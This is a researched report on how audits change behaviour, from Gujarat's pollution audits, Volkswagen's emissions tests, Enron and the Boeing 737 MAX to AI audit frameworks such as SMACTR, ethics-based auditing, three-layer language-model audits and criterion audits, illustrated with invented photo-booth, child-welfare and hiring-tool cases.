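Near the end of the experiment, the engineers made surprise checks at plants in the usual system too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, auditors in the usual system reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors had evidently been making up figures that complied without looking too good.

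Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. This was not simply because it attracted more honest people, since audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that hired them directly.

Plants in the new system then polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference for air pollution was small and not significant. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the result for air sound firmer than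 it is. Part of the average difference also comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the plants' records suggest that the readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst polluters, probably because honest audits gave plants slightly over a limit much less reason to clean up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than seven in ten cases where its own inspectors found a plant above ten times a limit, but in fewer than one in ten where the plant was at up to one and a half times the limit.

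Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Two comparisons offer clues, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, with no similar jump elsewhere. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants in the usual system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

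The economists estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. But the experiment covered one state and lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the rechecks might eventually have begun to collude with auditors. Pollution is also unusually easy to audit, because the law sets a numerical limit, an instrument measures the pollution, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement a few days later.

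According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. J-PAL's account of this expansion includes no later measurement of how honest the audits are. India has since issued national rules that also provide for random assignment, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that their success will depend on enforcement and on auditors' capacity and independence.

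### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests that measured their exhaust correctly, whereas the auditors in Gujarat misreported their measurements or took none. Regulators ran the tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Software in the car detected signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned, and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with this software worldwide.

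Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit organisation, uncovered this by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads, rather than by repeating the official test more carefully. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit, while the third car, a BMW, generally met it. The university published the results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

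A more independent tester would not have helped if it had used the same predictable laboratory test. The auditors' visits in Gujarat had the same weakness, because plants knew the dates in advance and could run their pollution controls just for the day. The engineers' unannounced rechecks were harder to game.

### Company accounts

The American energy company Enron published its accounts under written standards, and Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved them each year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The accounts hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues group Andersen with Gujarat's auditors and with the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to their clients' worst products before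 the 2008 financial crisis.

Besides creating the PCAOB, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It did not change who hires auditors. Three former heads of the SEC, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used a size threshold to isolate the effect of the act's internal-control rules. Companies with more than $75 million in publicly held shares had to comply from 2004, while smaller ones had several more years. Companies just above and just below the threshold were otherwise much alike. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously but paid higher audit fees, and on balance the rules lowered the market value of small companies. Management's own report and the auditor's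 check began together, so these effects cannot be attributed to the audit alone.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that when PCAOB inspectors criticised more of an accounting firm's work on internal controls, the firm went on to fail more of its clients' controls. Many of these clients had errors in their accounts, so the tougher opinions seem to have been deserved. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) looked at foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect these auditors, while others, including China's, refused at the time. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect reported more weaknesses in controls and warned more often that a client might go out of business, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups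 of auditors had not differed before inspectors gained access.

These results fit those from Gujarat, where the prospect of a recheck also made auditors stricter. But the results here are less conclusive because nobody can independently measure a company's true earnings, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs such as adverse opinions and unusual accounting entries. Counting discovered frauds would not solve the problem, since a fall could mean either fewer frauds or worse detection.

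Audit firms can also game inspections. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG admitted that senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked the files before the inspectors arrived.

### Aircraft

Flying has become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

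Safety assessments and certification surely helped make flying safer, but nobody can say how much. Over the same period, airlines adopted more reliable engines, flight simulators, and warning systems for high ground and nearby aircraft. Investigators published the causes of crashes, and manufacturers and airlines acted on them. All large airliners have to pass certification, so there are no uncertified ones to compare them with. The audits also helped spread the other improvements, for example by checking that new equipment worked, so the effects are hard to separate even in principle.

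The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the same system can fail. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software acted on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing had originally limited MCAS to moving the tail's stabiliser by 0.6 degrees per activation, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds. In the accidents, the crews faced several alarms at once, and the software activated again after each correction. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents. Different groups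 at the FAA had received fragments of information about it, so officials had trouble seeing the combined effect of the changes.

Much of the checking took place inside Boeing. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who examine designs on its behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a US House committee later published, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had also deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a regulator can be deceived whether or not it delegates.

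Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA delegated certification work for decades while accident rates fell, and it does not have enough specialists to examine everything itself. But delegation made it easier for a dangerous change to pass without an outsider reassessing the whole system. Certification had all four elements of an auditable process, from written requirements to the power to refuse approval, but the FAA could not use that power well without accurate information about the system it was approving.

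### When audits changed behaviour

The clearest change came where auditors had nothing to gain from a favourable result and someone else might repeat their work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of such a system depend on each other. Auditors who are paid more but face no rechecks can keep the extra money or pass it back to the client. Rechecks are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of an honest audit. These arguments are plausible, but the experimental evidence is only for all the reforms combined.

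The details would have to differ elsewhere. An auditor can learn to sample wastewater in a day but needs much longer to understand a large company's books, so the economists suggest that auditors in complex settings might serve a client for more than a year. The same reasoning applies to audits of complicated AI systems.

The check also has to measure the outcome that people care about, under conditions that the audited organisation cannot predict or arrange. Ontario's figures measured compliance instead of that outcome, and Volkswagen could predict the conditions of its laboratory test. This evidence comes from individual cases rather than a controlled comparison, but the cases are hard to explain any other way.

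Finally, somebody has to act on the finding. Clinicians often correct themselves, particularly when the feedback includes a plan, but the average gain is only a few percentage points. Where correction is expensive, as it was for Gujarat's plants, whether it happens depends largely on the penalty. False readings there fell by four-fifths, but plants slightly over the limit, which had little to fear from the regulator, changed little.

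## How does an internal audit of an AI system work, stage by stage?

SMACTR, the procedure that Raji and colleagues published in January 2020, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is any document or record that the work produces. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. The ninth, Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose partners included Google.

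"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" explains the procedure through an imaginary consultancy, Company X, which builds AI for clients. Company X has adopted the principles of transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy, which correspond to the five that Jobin and colleagues found in more than half of the ethics guidelines they reviewed. One invented client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., installs photo booths and wants a camera that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool for screening suspected child abuse, similar to some that researchers had already studied in real child welfare agencies.

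### Why inside the company, and before launch?

Outsiders usually audit a system after its launch, when it may already have harmed people, and they often see only its outputs. Internal auditors can read the training data, test earlier versions of the model and talk to the engineers. If the smile detector misses some customers' smiles, they may be able to trace the fault to a particular decision and get it changed before anyone uses the booth. They can also recommend that the company abandon a product or change how it develops all its products. Their documents can help outside auditors later.

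*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social network's recommendation system from outside, with only part of the code. Its results include a list of points where the researchers could get no further without asking engineers or seeing settings that the company had not disclosed. A SMACTR audit would normally obtain this information during the mapping and artifact collection stages, but only because the company cooperates.

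Engineers already test their products before launch, but mostly for reliability. Raji and colleagues compare this with a power station that supplies electricity without interruption but pollutes the area around it. A smile detector could pass every ordinary accuracy test and still fail a minority of customers. SMACTR therefore adds a separate check against the company's principles. Its creators describe this check as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", the opposite of how AI developers usually work.

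The table shows who contributes what.

| Stage | From the product and engineering teams | From the auditors | Joint, or drawn from both teams' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, statement of AI principles | Ethical review, social impact assessment | |
| Mapping | Existing design records | Stakeholder map, interview transcripts or report | First version of the FMEA |
| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets, other design documents | Audit checklist | |
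| Testing | Access to the system | Test results, ethical risk analysis chart | Updated FMEA |
| Reflection | | Summary report | Remediation plan, algorithmic design history file |

### Scoping

The audit starts with two documents from the product team, one setting out what the product should do and the other confirming the principles it has to respect. The auditors use them to decide what to investigate. They list the intended uses and look for similar products, in their own company or elsewhere, that have already caused problems. They hardly examine the system itself at this stage.

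They then write an ethical review, which considers who the product is likely to affect and how, and whether those effects fit the principles. Developers often fail to notice their own assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want an internal review board with a range of viewpoints, including independent experts and people from marginalised groups. The board would be modelled on the ethics boards that protect patients in medical research. One suggested technique is to have reviewers give a first opinion and then consider whether they might come to regret it.

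This review draws much of its material from a social impact assessment. The auditors identify how the system could change people's lives, including their health, communities, property and rights, and then judge how severe each harm would be in the setting where the client will use the product.

For the photo booth, the worst outcomes they foresee are inconvenience and customers who feel excluded. The screening tool could contribute to a child's death or the separation of a family. It also raises more design questions, because a child welfare agency can use a model in many ways. For instance, a score that a social worker reads after forming her own opinion carries different risks from one used to decide which reports anyone reads.

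### Mapping

In the second stage, before any testing, auditors find out who built each part of the system, obtain these people's cooperation and review the records of earlier versions. The stakeholder map lists everyone involved in the product and in the audit and what each person did, so the company knows whom to ask if something goes wrong later. The auditors also gather a map of the development process and an overview of the engineering, which matters most when a product combines several models.

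Auditors interview engineers and managers to learn what these records leave out. Raji and colleagues borrow this method from ethnography, the close study of how people live and work. They worry about decisions that are sensible on their own but cause harm in combination. For example, an engineer may choose a dataset because it is large and free, and a colleague may choose a model because it runs fast, without either knowing how the two choices together will affect customers.

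The interviews should also identify the value judgments behind the tool's settings. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reports to a child welfare agency concern children in serious danger. At one setting, the screening tool flags 90 of these children and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 reports, or 495 families. At a more sensitive setting, it flags 97 of the children but also 15% of the other reports, or 1,485 families. Accuracy measures cannot determine whether finding seven more children justifies investigating 990 more families. Someone at Company X or the agency has to decide, and the auditors should record who decided and why.

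Auditors use these considerations in the FMEA, the ranked list of possible failures that engineers use in aerospace and elsewhere. For the screening tool, the list includes false alarms that overwhelm staff or break up families that could have recovered, and missed cases that end in a child's injury or death. Both threaten the principle of safety. For the smile detector, the list includes excluding customers who express happiness differently, such as some people with autism, and customers whose culture expects a serious face in photographs. The booth's design excludes these customers even if it detects smiles accurately.

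### Artifact collection

Auditors next draw up a checklist of every document that development should have produced and check which ones exist. A missing document may mean that a team skipped a step. The auditors can make the product team write it or, if necessary, write it themselves.

Model cards and datasheets are especially useful documents. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a model's intended use, how developers built it, what they assumed, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, records how someone collected a dataset, whether the collection had an ethical review, and whether the data concern people. Ideally, the product team writes both during development. Model cards are more widely used than SMACTR as a whole. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that Google Cloud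 already used them for some of its models, and many developers now publish one with each major release.

The smile detector's model card warns against treating a smile as proof that somebody is happy. Its datasheet describes CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of faces, labelled for features such as smiles and glasses. Raji and colleagues report that 58.1% of the faces are female, 77.8% belong to people aged 45 or under, 14.2% are lighter-skinned and 85.8% are darker-skinned.

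Raji and colleagues give CelebA's skin-tone figures the wrong way round. Their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), lists 14.2% of the dataset's faces as darker and 85.8% as lighter. Other papers agree with this. *Color Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy* (Muthukumar, 2019) describes the celebrities in such datasets as overwhelmingly light-skinned, and *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) found too many light faces in CelebAMask-HQ, a set of images selected from CelebA. Merler and colleagues caution that researchers have drawn the line between lighter and darker differently for different datasets, so the exact percentages are rough, but lighter faces are clearly the majority in CelebA.

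Raji and colleagues do not describe any documents for the screening tool at this stage. A datasheet for it would have to explain where the case records came from. Families that rely on public services appear more often in official records than families that pay for private ones, so a model might learn to treat poverty as a sign of danger.

### Testing

The auditors now use the system themselves to test for failures, starting with those the FMEA ranks highest. They also read the collected documents for signs that the product could violate a principle. The tests vary more between audits than any other part of the procedure, because a photo booth needs different tests from a system used by a child welfare agency.

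The SMACTR auditors' main method is adversarial testing, or trying to make the system fail. Security researchers do this by imitating an attacker. SMACTR's auditors choose inputs that might produce unfair or harmful results, including inputs that combine characteristics. A smile detector may work tolerably for older people and for dark-skinned people but badly for older people with dark skin, and separate tests of age and skin tone would not show this.

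For the photo booth, the auditors might look for pictures that confuse the detector, such as two photographs of the same person that differ only in the smile. For the screening tool, they make up data for a variety of families and run it through the model. They can change one detail that tends to correlate with race or income, such as the neighbourhood, and see whether the score changes.

The results go into an ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk as high, mid or low by likelihood and severity. Severity comes from the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood from how often the failure occurred in the adversarial tests. This way of estimating likelihood is questionable. If the detector fails on 20 of 50 photographs that auditors picked because they look difficult, its failure rate among customers may not be 40%. The tests can show that a failure is possible,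 but auditors would also need a sample of ordinary customers to learn how common it is.

On the imaginary chart, both products threaten privacy because one uses records about children and the other uses faces, which can identify people. The smile detector also threatens the principle of justice because it works less well for groups that are rare in its training data.

### Reflection

In the last stage, auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and complete the risk analysis. They have to consider how people will use the product, which may differ from what its designers intended. For example, a shop might use the smile detector to measure customer satisfaction, although its designers only considered photographs.

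The auditors and engineers then write a remediation plan that sets out the main risks and what the engineers will do about them. All the documents, from the product requirements to the test results, go into an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the one for medical devices. The auditors condense the file into a summary report for the company's leadership and product team.

Happy-Go-Lucky's smile detector can go ahead after some changes. Company X could retrain the model with more pictures of the groups that CelebA lacks, and present smiling as a good pose for a photograph rather than as evidence of an emotion. The automatic trigger would be off until the customer agreed to it on the screen, so customers who don't smile could still take a picture by hand. A notice would explain how the company stores pictures of faces. Several of these changes don't require altering the model.

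The screening tool has no such simple remedy. Company X may pause or cancel the project while it considers whether anyone should build such a tool, and whether its own team can carry out the remediation plan. An audit after launch could reach the same conclusion, but by then the agency would already have acted on the tool's scores.

### Does a fixed procedure make the findings credible?

Every stage depends on somebody's judgement, and an engineer who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the auditor's opinion. To address this, Raji and colleagues draw on procedural justice, the idea that people accept an unwelcome result more readily if they consider the process fair and thorough. If the auditors commit to known steps, the engineers can check that the auditors followed them. The auditors should also keep to a code of conduct. In finance, companies that suspected dishonesty or secrecy in an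 auditor's methods tended to dismiss the results.

This argument is more convincing for engineers, who take part in the audit, than for the public. SMACTR does not require Company X to publish the summary report, whereas *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* has the auditor publish one. An outsider who can read neither the report nor the file has to take the company's word that it followed the procedure.

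Testing produces most of the findings but has the least fixed procedure of any stage. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which adapts SMACTR for health care, calls testing the hardest part to standardise. Two competent teams could follow all five stages, test different things and disagree about whether a product is safe.

Auditors can also follow a sound procedure and still miss a factual error. Suppose Company X's auditors copied the reversed skin-tone figures into their datasheet. When the remediation plan called for more pictures of under-represented groups, the engineers would collect more light-skinned faces, and the detector could become less reliable for dark-skinned customers. The audit file would contain every document on the checklist, but it would help someone find the mistake only if they opened the source cited in the datasheet.

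### Uses since 2020

SMACTR has few documented uses, and the fullest comes from a hospital. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues audited a model that some of them had developed to find hip fractures on X-rays in an emergency department. They tested it on 400 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of which showed a fracture. The model found 95.5% of the fractures and raised a false alarm on 0.5% of the other X-rays, outperforming every doctor who took the same test.

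The audit began with the model's intended use and effects, such as faster admission and fewer unnecessary scans. In the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team scored each failure from 1 to 4 on severity and on frequency. A 4 for severity meant the failure could injure or kill a patient, and a 4 for frequency meant it could happen several times a day. The team left out the usual score for detection because hospital staff would have had trouble noticing most of the errors.

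The team then compared the model's performance by patients' age and sex and by type of fracture, and found nothing alarming. But when a radiologist reviewed all ten of the model's errors, abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease, seemed to turn up too often. The team checked the 400 X-rays again and found six with such bones. The model had misread three of them, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. It had also missed a badly displaced fracture, which a doctor would normally consider easy to see.

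Six X-rays are too few for a reliable error rate, and the team presents the result as a lead to investigate. It is still the kind of result SMACTR is meant to produce, since an average over 400 X-rays had hidden it and nobody had thought to define the group in advance. The proposed response was to monitor such cases and, if the problem proved real, to stop using the model on patients with deformed bones. Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions can create a two-tier service, in which some patients receive worse care.

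However, an ordinary test at a second hospital, not the audit, revealed the most serious problem. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the model was almost as good as before at ranking fractures above healthy hips. But the team had used Australian patients to choose the score at which the model reported a fracture, and that score was far too high for the new hospital. The model found only 75% of the fractures there, which the team considered unusable in practice. A much lower cut-off raised this to 97.4%, but the share of healthy hips that the model correctly cleared fell from 100% to 87.8%. A company that ran a SMACTR audit but skipped this kind of test could easily have missed the fault.

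The hospital had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so the team could not check whether the model was equally accurate across racial and ethnic groups. A company might also lack the data to test its system against its principle of fairness, but the audit would at least record that gap.

*Auditing Algorithms* (2020), a student thesis at Radboud University, also tested SMACTR on a Dutch language model adapted to judge whether a text is positive or negative. It concluded that internal audits could help developers notice harmful behaviour early. Both examples suggest that people outside Google can follow the procedure. Neither involved a company that stood to lose money if the auditors objected, so they are poor evidence of what would happen to the screening tool.

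### What the company still decides

SMACTR has no pass mark. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to want one, for example to know how close to equal a model's performance has to be across different groups. They point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggest that ethics could have similar standards. Until it does, the company decides what is acceptable. If the smile detector recognises 97% of light-skinned customers' smiles and 91% of dark-skinned customers', Company X can decide whether the six-point gap is too large after seeing it, when it already knows that saying yes would delay the launch.

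*A Framework for Assurance Audits* avoids this by judging a system against a particular regulation or other standard. Liu and colleagues reject turning FMEA scores into a pass mark, but they recommend minimum levels of performance, called hard stops, that everyone agrees on beforehand. If the system falls below one, the hospital stops using it immediately. Company X could adopt the same rule without changing any of SMACTR's five stages.

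The company also chooses which systems to audit. Raji and colleagues write for organisations that have already decided to hold an audit. They treat the selection of systems as a separate problem and allow a lighter version of the procedure. A company could therefore put its photo booth through all five stages, give the screening tool a quick review, and still truthfully say that it audits its AI.

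The auditors also cannot stop a launch. They present their findings to the leadership and the product team, and the framework's diagram, which Liu and colleagues reproduce, places the decision to go ahead after the audit. Raji and colleagues hope that a thorough procedure will persuade managers to act. Persuasion may be enough for the photo booth, where the changes are cheap. But if Company X cancels the screening tool, it loses a client, and the managers who decide may well be the ones who would bear that loss.

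Because the cases are invented, they cannot show how often managers would listen, or even whether the audits would find anything. Raji and colleagues conclude that the smile detector works less well for some groups, but nobody built or tested a detector. Their worked example for the photo booth includes templates for most of the documents but omits the test results, interview transcripts, design history file and summary report. The paper therefore doesn't indicate how long an audit takes, what it costs, or how often auditors notice something that a good engineer would have missed. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) instead developed its procedure through pilots. It also treats the audit of a machine learning system as continuous, whereas SMACTR concentrates on the period before launch.

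### The independence of internal auditors

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, which makes it hard to be objective. An audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. They advise auditors to stay aware of their own biases and their employer's. They also point out that industries with a long record of internal audits, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, combine them with other required checks.

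Self-awareness does little to protect an auditor whose manager decides whether she is promoted. In large companies, the head of internal audit commonly reports to a committee of the board, which makes it harder for a manager to interfere. SMACTR includes no such reporting line and no safeguard against dismissal. In Tech Brew's *How Are We Fighting Their Bias?* (2020), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, said that audits by research and advocacy groups had done the most to bring about systemic change. These groups cannot see as much as an employee can, but their jobs do not depend on the company they criticise.

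Within about a year of SMACTR's publication, two of its creators, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left Google in disputes over how the company treats internal critics. They had led its Ethical AI team together. In November 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She wrote that she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had reviewed the paper and how, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues, criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and objected to the email as unworthy of a manager.

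Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her for her criticism. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper left out recent work on reducing the harms it described. Members of her team replied that Google had often approved papers at short notice.

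Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. According to press reports, she had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

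Both sides in these disputes agree that Google's managers decided whether employees could publish criticism of a technology important to the company, and that Google decided whether the critics kept their jobs. An internal auditor at Company X would be in the same position when she recommended cancelling the screening tool. The disputes do not show what Google does with an auditor's findings, because neither concerned a SMACTR audit and the accounts conflict.

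## What other AI audit frameworks exist, and how do they differ?

Under SMACTR, the company decides which systems to audit, what result is acceptable and whether to launch. Outsiders have more say under other frameworks, such as ethics-based auditing, a three-layer approach to auditing language models, the criterion audit, and certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

To compare these frameworks, suppose the hiring tool's vendor now rents a language model from a large AI developer and uses it to score CVs. The vendor still promises fairness, which it defines as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between women and men. When 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, the tool shortlists 40 of each, so the ratio is 1.0.

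The new version still has three faults. It displays the shortlist 20 names to a page, and many recruiters read only the first page, which has 15 men and 5 women. The language model gives low scores to CVs with gaps in employment, which harms people who have been seriously ill. Nobody at the vendor repeats the fairness test when the developer updates the model.

### Ethics-based auditing

An ethics-based audit checks whether the behaviour of a person, an organisation or a system is consistent with stated principles. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, apply it to questions about what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law.

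The organisation may choose its own principles as the criteria, as long as they are coherent and justifiable. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, reviewed existing procedures and found that they largely follow the same eight steps:

1. Describe the system's purpose.
2. Define verifiable criteria.
3. Disclose how the system uses data and who is involved.
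4. Assess its effects on individuals, communities and the environment.
5. Decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is.
7. Document the results.
8. Review them periodically.

The auditor may be an employee, a contractor, an industry association or a government body, but must work outside the organisation's usual chain of command. The auditor verifies the organisation's claims and makes sure it has the records to answer later questions from authorities or from people affected by a decision. Managers remain responsible for the system and decide what to do about the findings.

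An auditor can therefore judge whether the vendor's conduct matches its principle, but not whether the principle is the right one. Where definitions of fairness conflict, Mökander and colleagues care less about which one an organisation picks than about whether it explains and publicly justifies the choice. This is realistic, since no audit can settle a dispute in moral philosophy, but it also means that a vendor with a narrow definition gets an easier audit.

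The hiring tool is fair by the vendor's own definition. A good auditor might discover the problem with the first page at step 4 by asking recruiters how they use the list, but the procedure does not require that question. The auditor would probably find the missing retests, because Mökander and colleagues want audits to be continuous and decisions to be traceable. The problem with employment gaps would be harder to detect, because auditors cannot measure a disparity without knowing who belongs to the affected group, and the vendor does not ask applicants about their health.

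Some ethics-based audits do not test any technology. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) reports that the audit the drug company AstraZeneca commissioned in 2021 covered the company's governance and selected projects, but included no technical audit of an AI system.

### Three layers for language models

One company usually trains a language model, and many others build products on it. An audit of a single product can miss the developer's earlier decisions, and an audit of the model cannot anticipate every use. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes three linked audits, all by independent outsiders who work closely with the company.

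The governance audit examines the developer as an organisation. Auditors review how it manages quality and risk, record the model's development chronologically, and map who is responsible for what. This audit requires the most access, including to staff, internal documents and training data. The developer's management receives the full report, which usually stays confidential.

The model audit takes place after the initial training and before release. Since auditors cannot test every use, they choose characteristics that matter ethically, carry over into products and can be measured with existing tools. The proposal suggests at least four:

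- performance across many tasks;
- robustness to unexpected or hostile inputs;
- information security, or how hard it is to extract personal data that the model has memorised;
- truthfulness.

An auditor might test truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on 38 subjects that yields a percentage score. A high score does not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. Auditors also have to keep replacing such tests as models master them. The audit ends with a report on what the model can do and where it fails.

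The application audit examines a product built on the model. Auditors first check whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the developer intended. They then assess its effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. They can usually do this without direct access to the model. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of the results to be public.

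The example of employment gaps shows how each layer depends on the others. A model that associates gaps with unreliability may do no harm in a spelling checker but can lose a job applicant an interview. What counts as unjust discrimination also varies between countries, so the model auditors can do little more than report the association. The application auditors can then test for it, for example with pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. If the tool scores them differently, they report the result to the developer, and the governance auditors check that the developer has a process for acting on it. The application auditors might not think to test for gaps without the model audit, and nobody would learn that applicants were being harmed if the tool weren't tested. If there were no governance audit, the developer could ignore the result and repeat the fault in its next model.

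The application audit covers effects on people, so it should also reveal the problem with the first page. It should reveal the missing retests too, because auditors check for a plan to monitor the product after launch. In principle, this is the only one of the four frameworks that would reveal all three faults.

In practice, the hiring tool might never receive a full audit. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits but recommend using application audits more selectively. They considered governance audits for companies that build products on language models, but thought these would be hard to carry out because there are so many such companies. They leave open who should do the auditing, and their proposal is a blueprint rather than the result of a trial.

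### Criterion audits

Khoa Lam and colleagues at BABL AI, a company that sells audits, modelled the criterion audit on financial auditing. Investors rely on an auditor's opinion that a company's accounts follow accounting standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* is meant to let the public rely similarly on an auditor's opinion that an AI system meets a law or standard.

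A criterion is a condition that an auditor can check against evidence to reach an unambiguous opinion. A system complies only if it meets every criterion. For New York City's hiring law, Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria, eight on the statistics of bias, three on governance and three on risk assessment.

The auditor first learns how the tool works and who uses it. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion and checks whether the evidence is genuine. Finally, the auditor publishes a report and certifies the outcome. The table follows one criterion, slightly simplified, through this process.

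| Part of the audit | In the case of the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The vendor discloses the impact ratio of every group that the tool selects less often than the most selected group |
| Further condition | If a ratio is below 0.8, the vendor justifies why the group is at a disadvantage |
| Evidence | The number of applicants and shortlisted candidates in each group, the calculation and its margin of error |
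| Verification | The vendor repeats the calculation while the auditor watches |
| Opinion | The auditor states whether the tool meets this criterion, and then gives an overall outcome |

The earlier version of the tool, with a ratio of 0.75, could meet this criterion despite falling below 0.8 if the vendor disclosed the ratio and justified it convincingly. A pass means that the vendor has analysed bias properly, but an employer could easily mistake it for a finding that the tool is unbiased.

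Another criterion requires a test of statistical significance. If the tool shortlists 15 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, but chance could easily explain the difference. The ratio is the same for 150 of 500 women and 200 of 500 men, but chance is then a very unlikely explanation.

The governance criteria require the vendor to have a person or committee that is accountable for bias and has enough influence to change the product. New York's law does not require this, but Lam and colleagues added it because they consider the statistics only as reliable as the work that produced them.

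An auditor can test the system directly or verify tests that the company has run. The New York criteria are designed for the second approach, which is cheaper for a company that has many algorithms and its own audit team. Lam and colleagues also argue that auditors who run the tests may be too close to them to judge impartially, though they concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. The impartiality argument is weak, because the company has an even stronger interest in a favourable result. An auditor who reviewed only the paperwork could easily have missed the false pollution readings in Gujarat.

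For the hiring tool, the audit depends much on the vendor's own risk assessment. Lam and colleagues discuss a case similar to the first-page problem. If the assessment mentions that recruiters favour candidates on the first page, the auditor who reads it should alert the colleague who checks the statistics. That colleague could object that the vendor has measured the wrong outcome. If appearing on the first page counts as selection, the selection rates are 5% for women and 15% for men, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls from 1.0 to 0.33.

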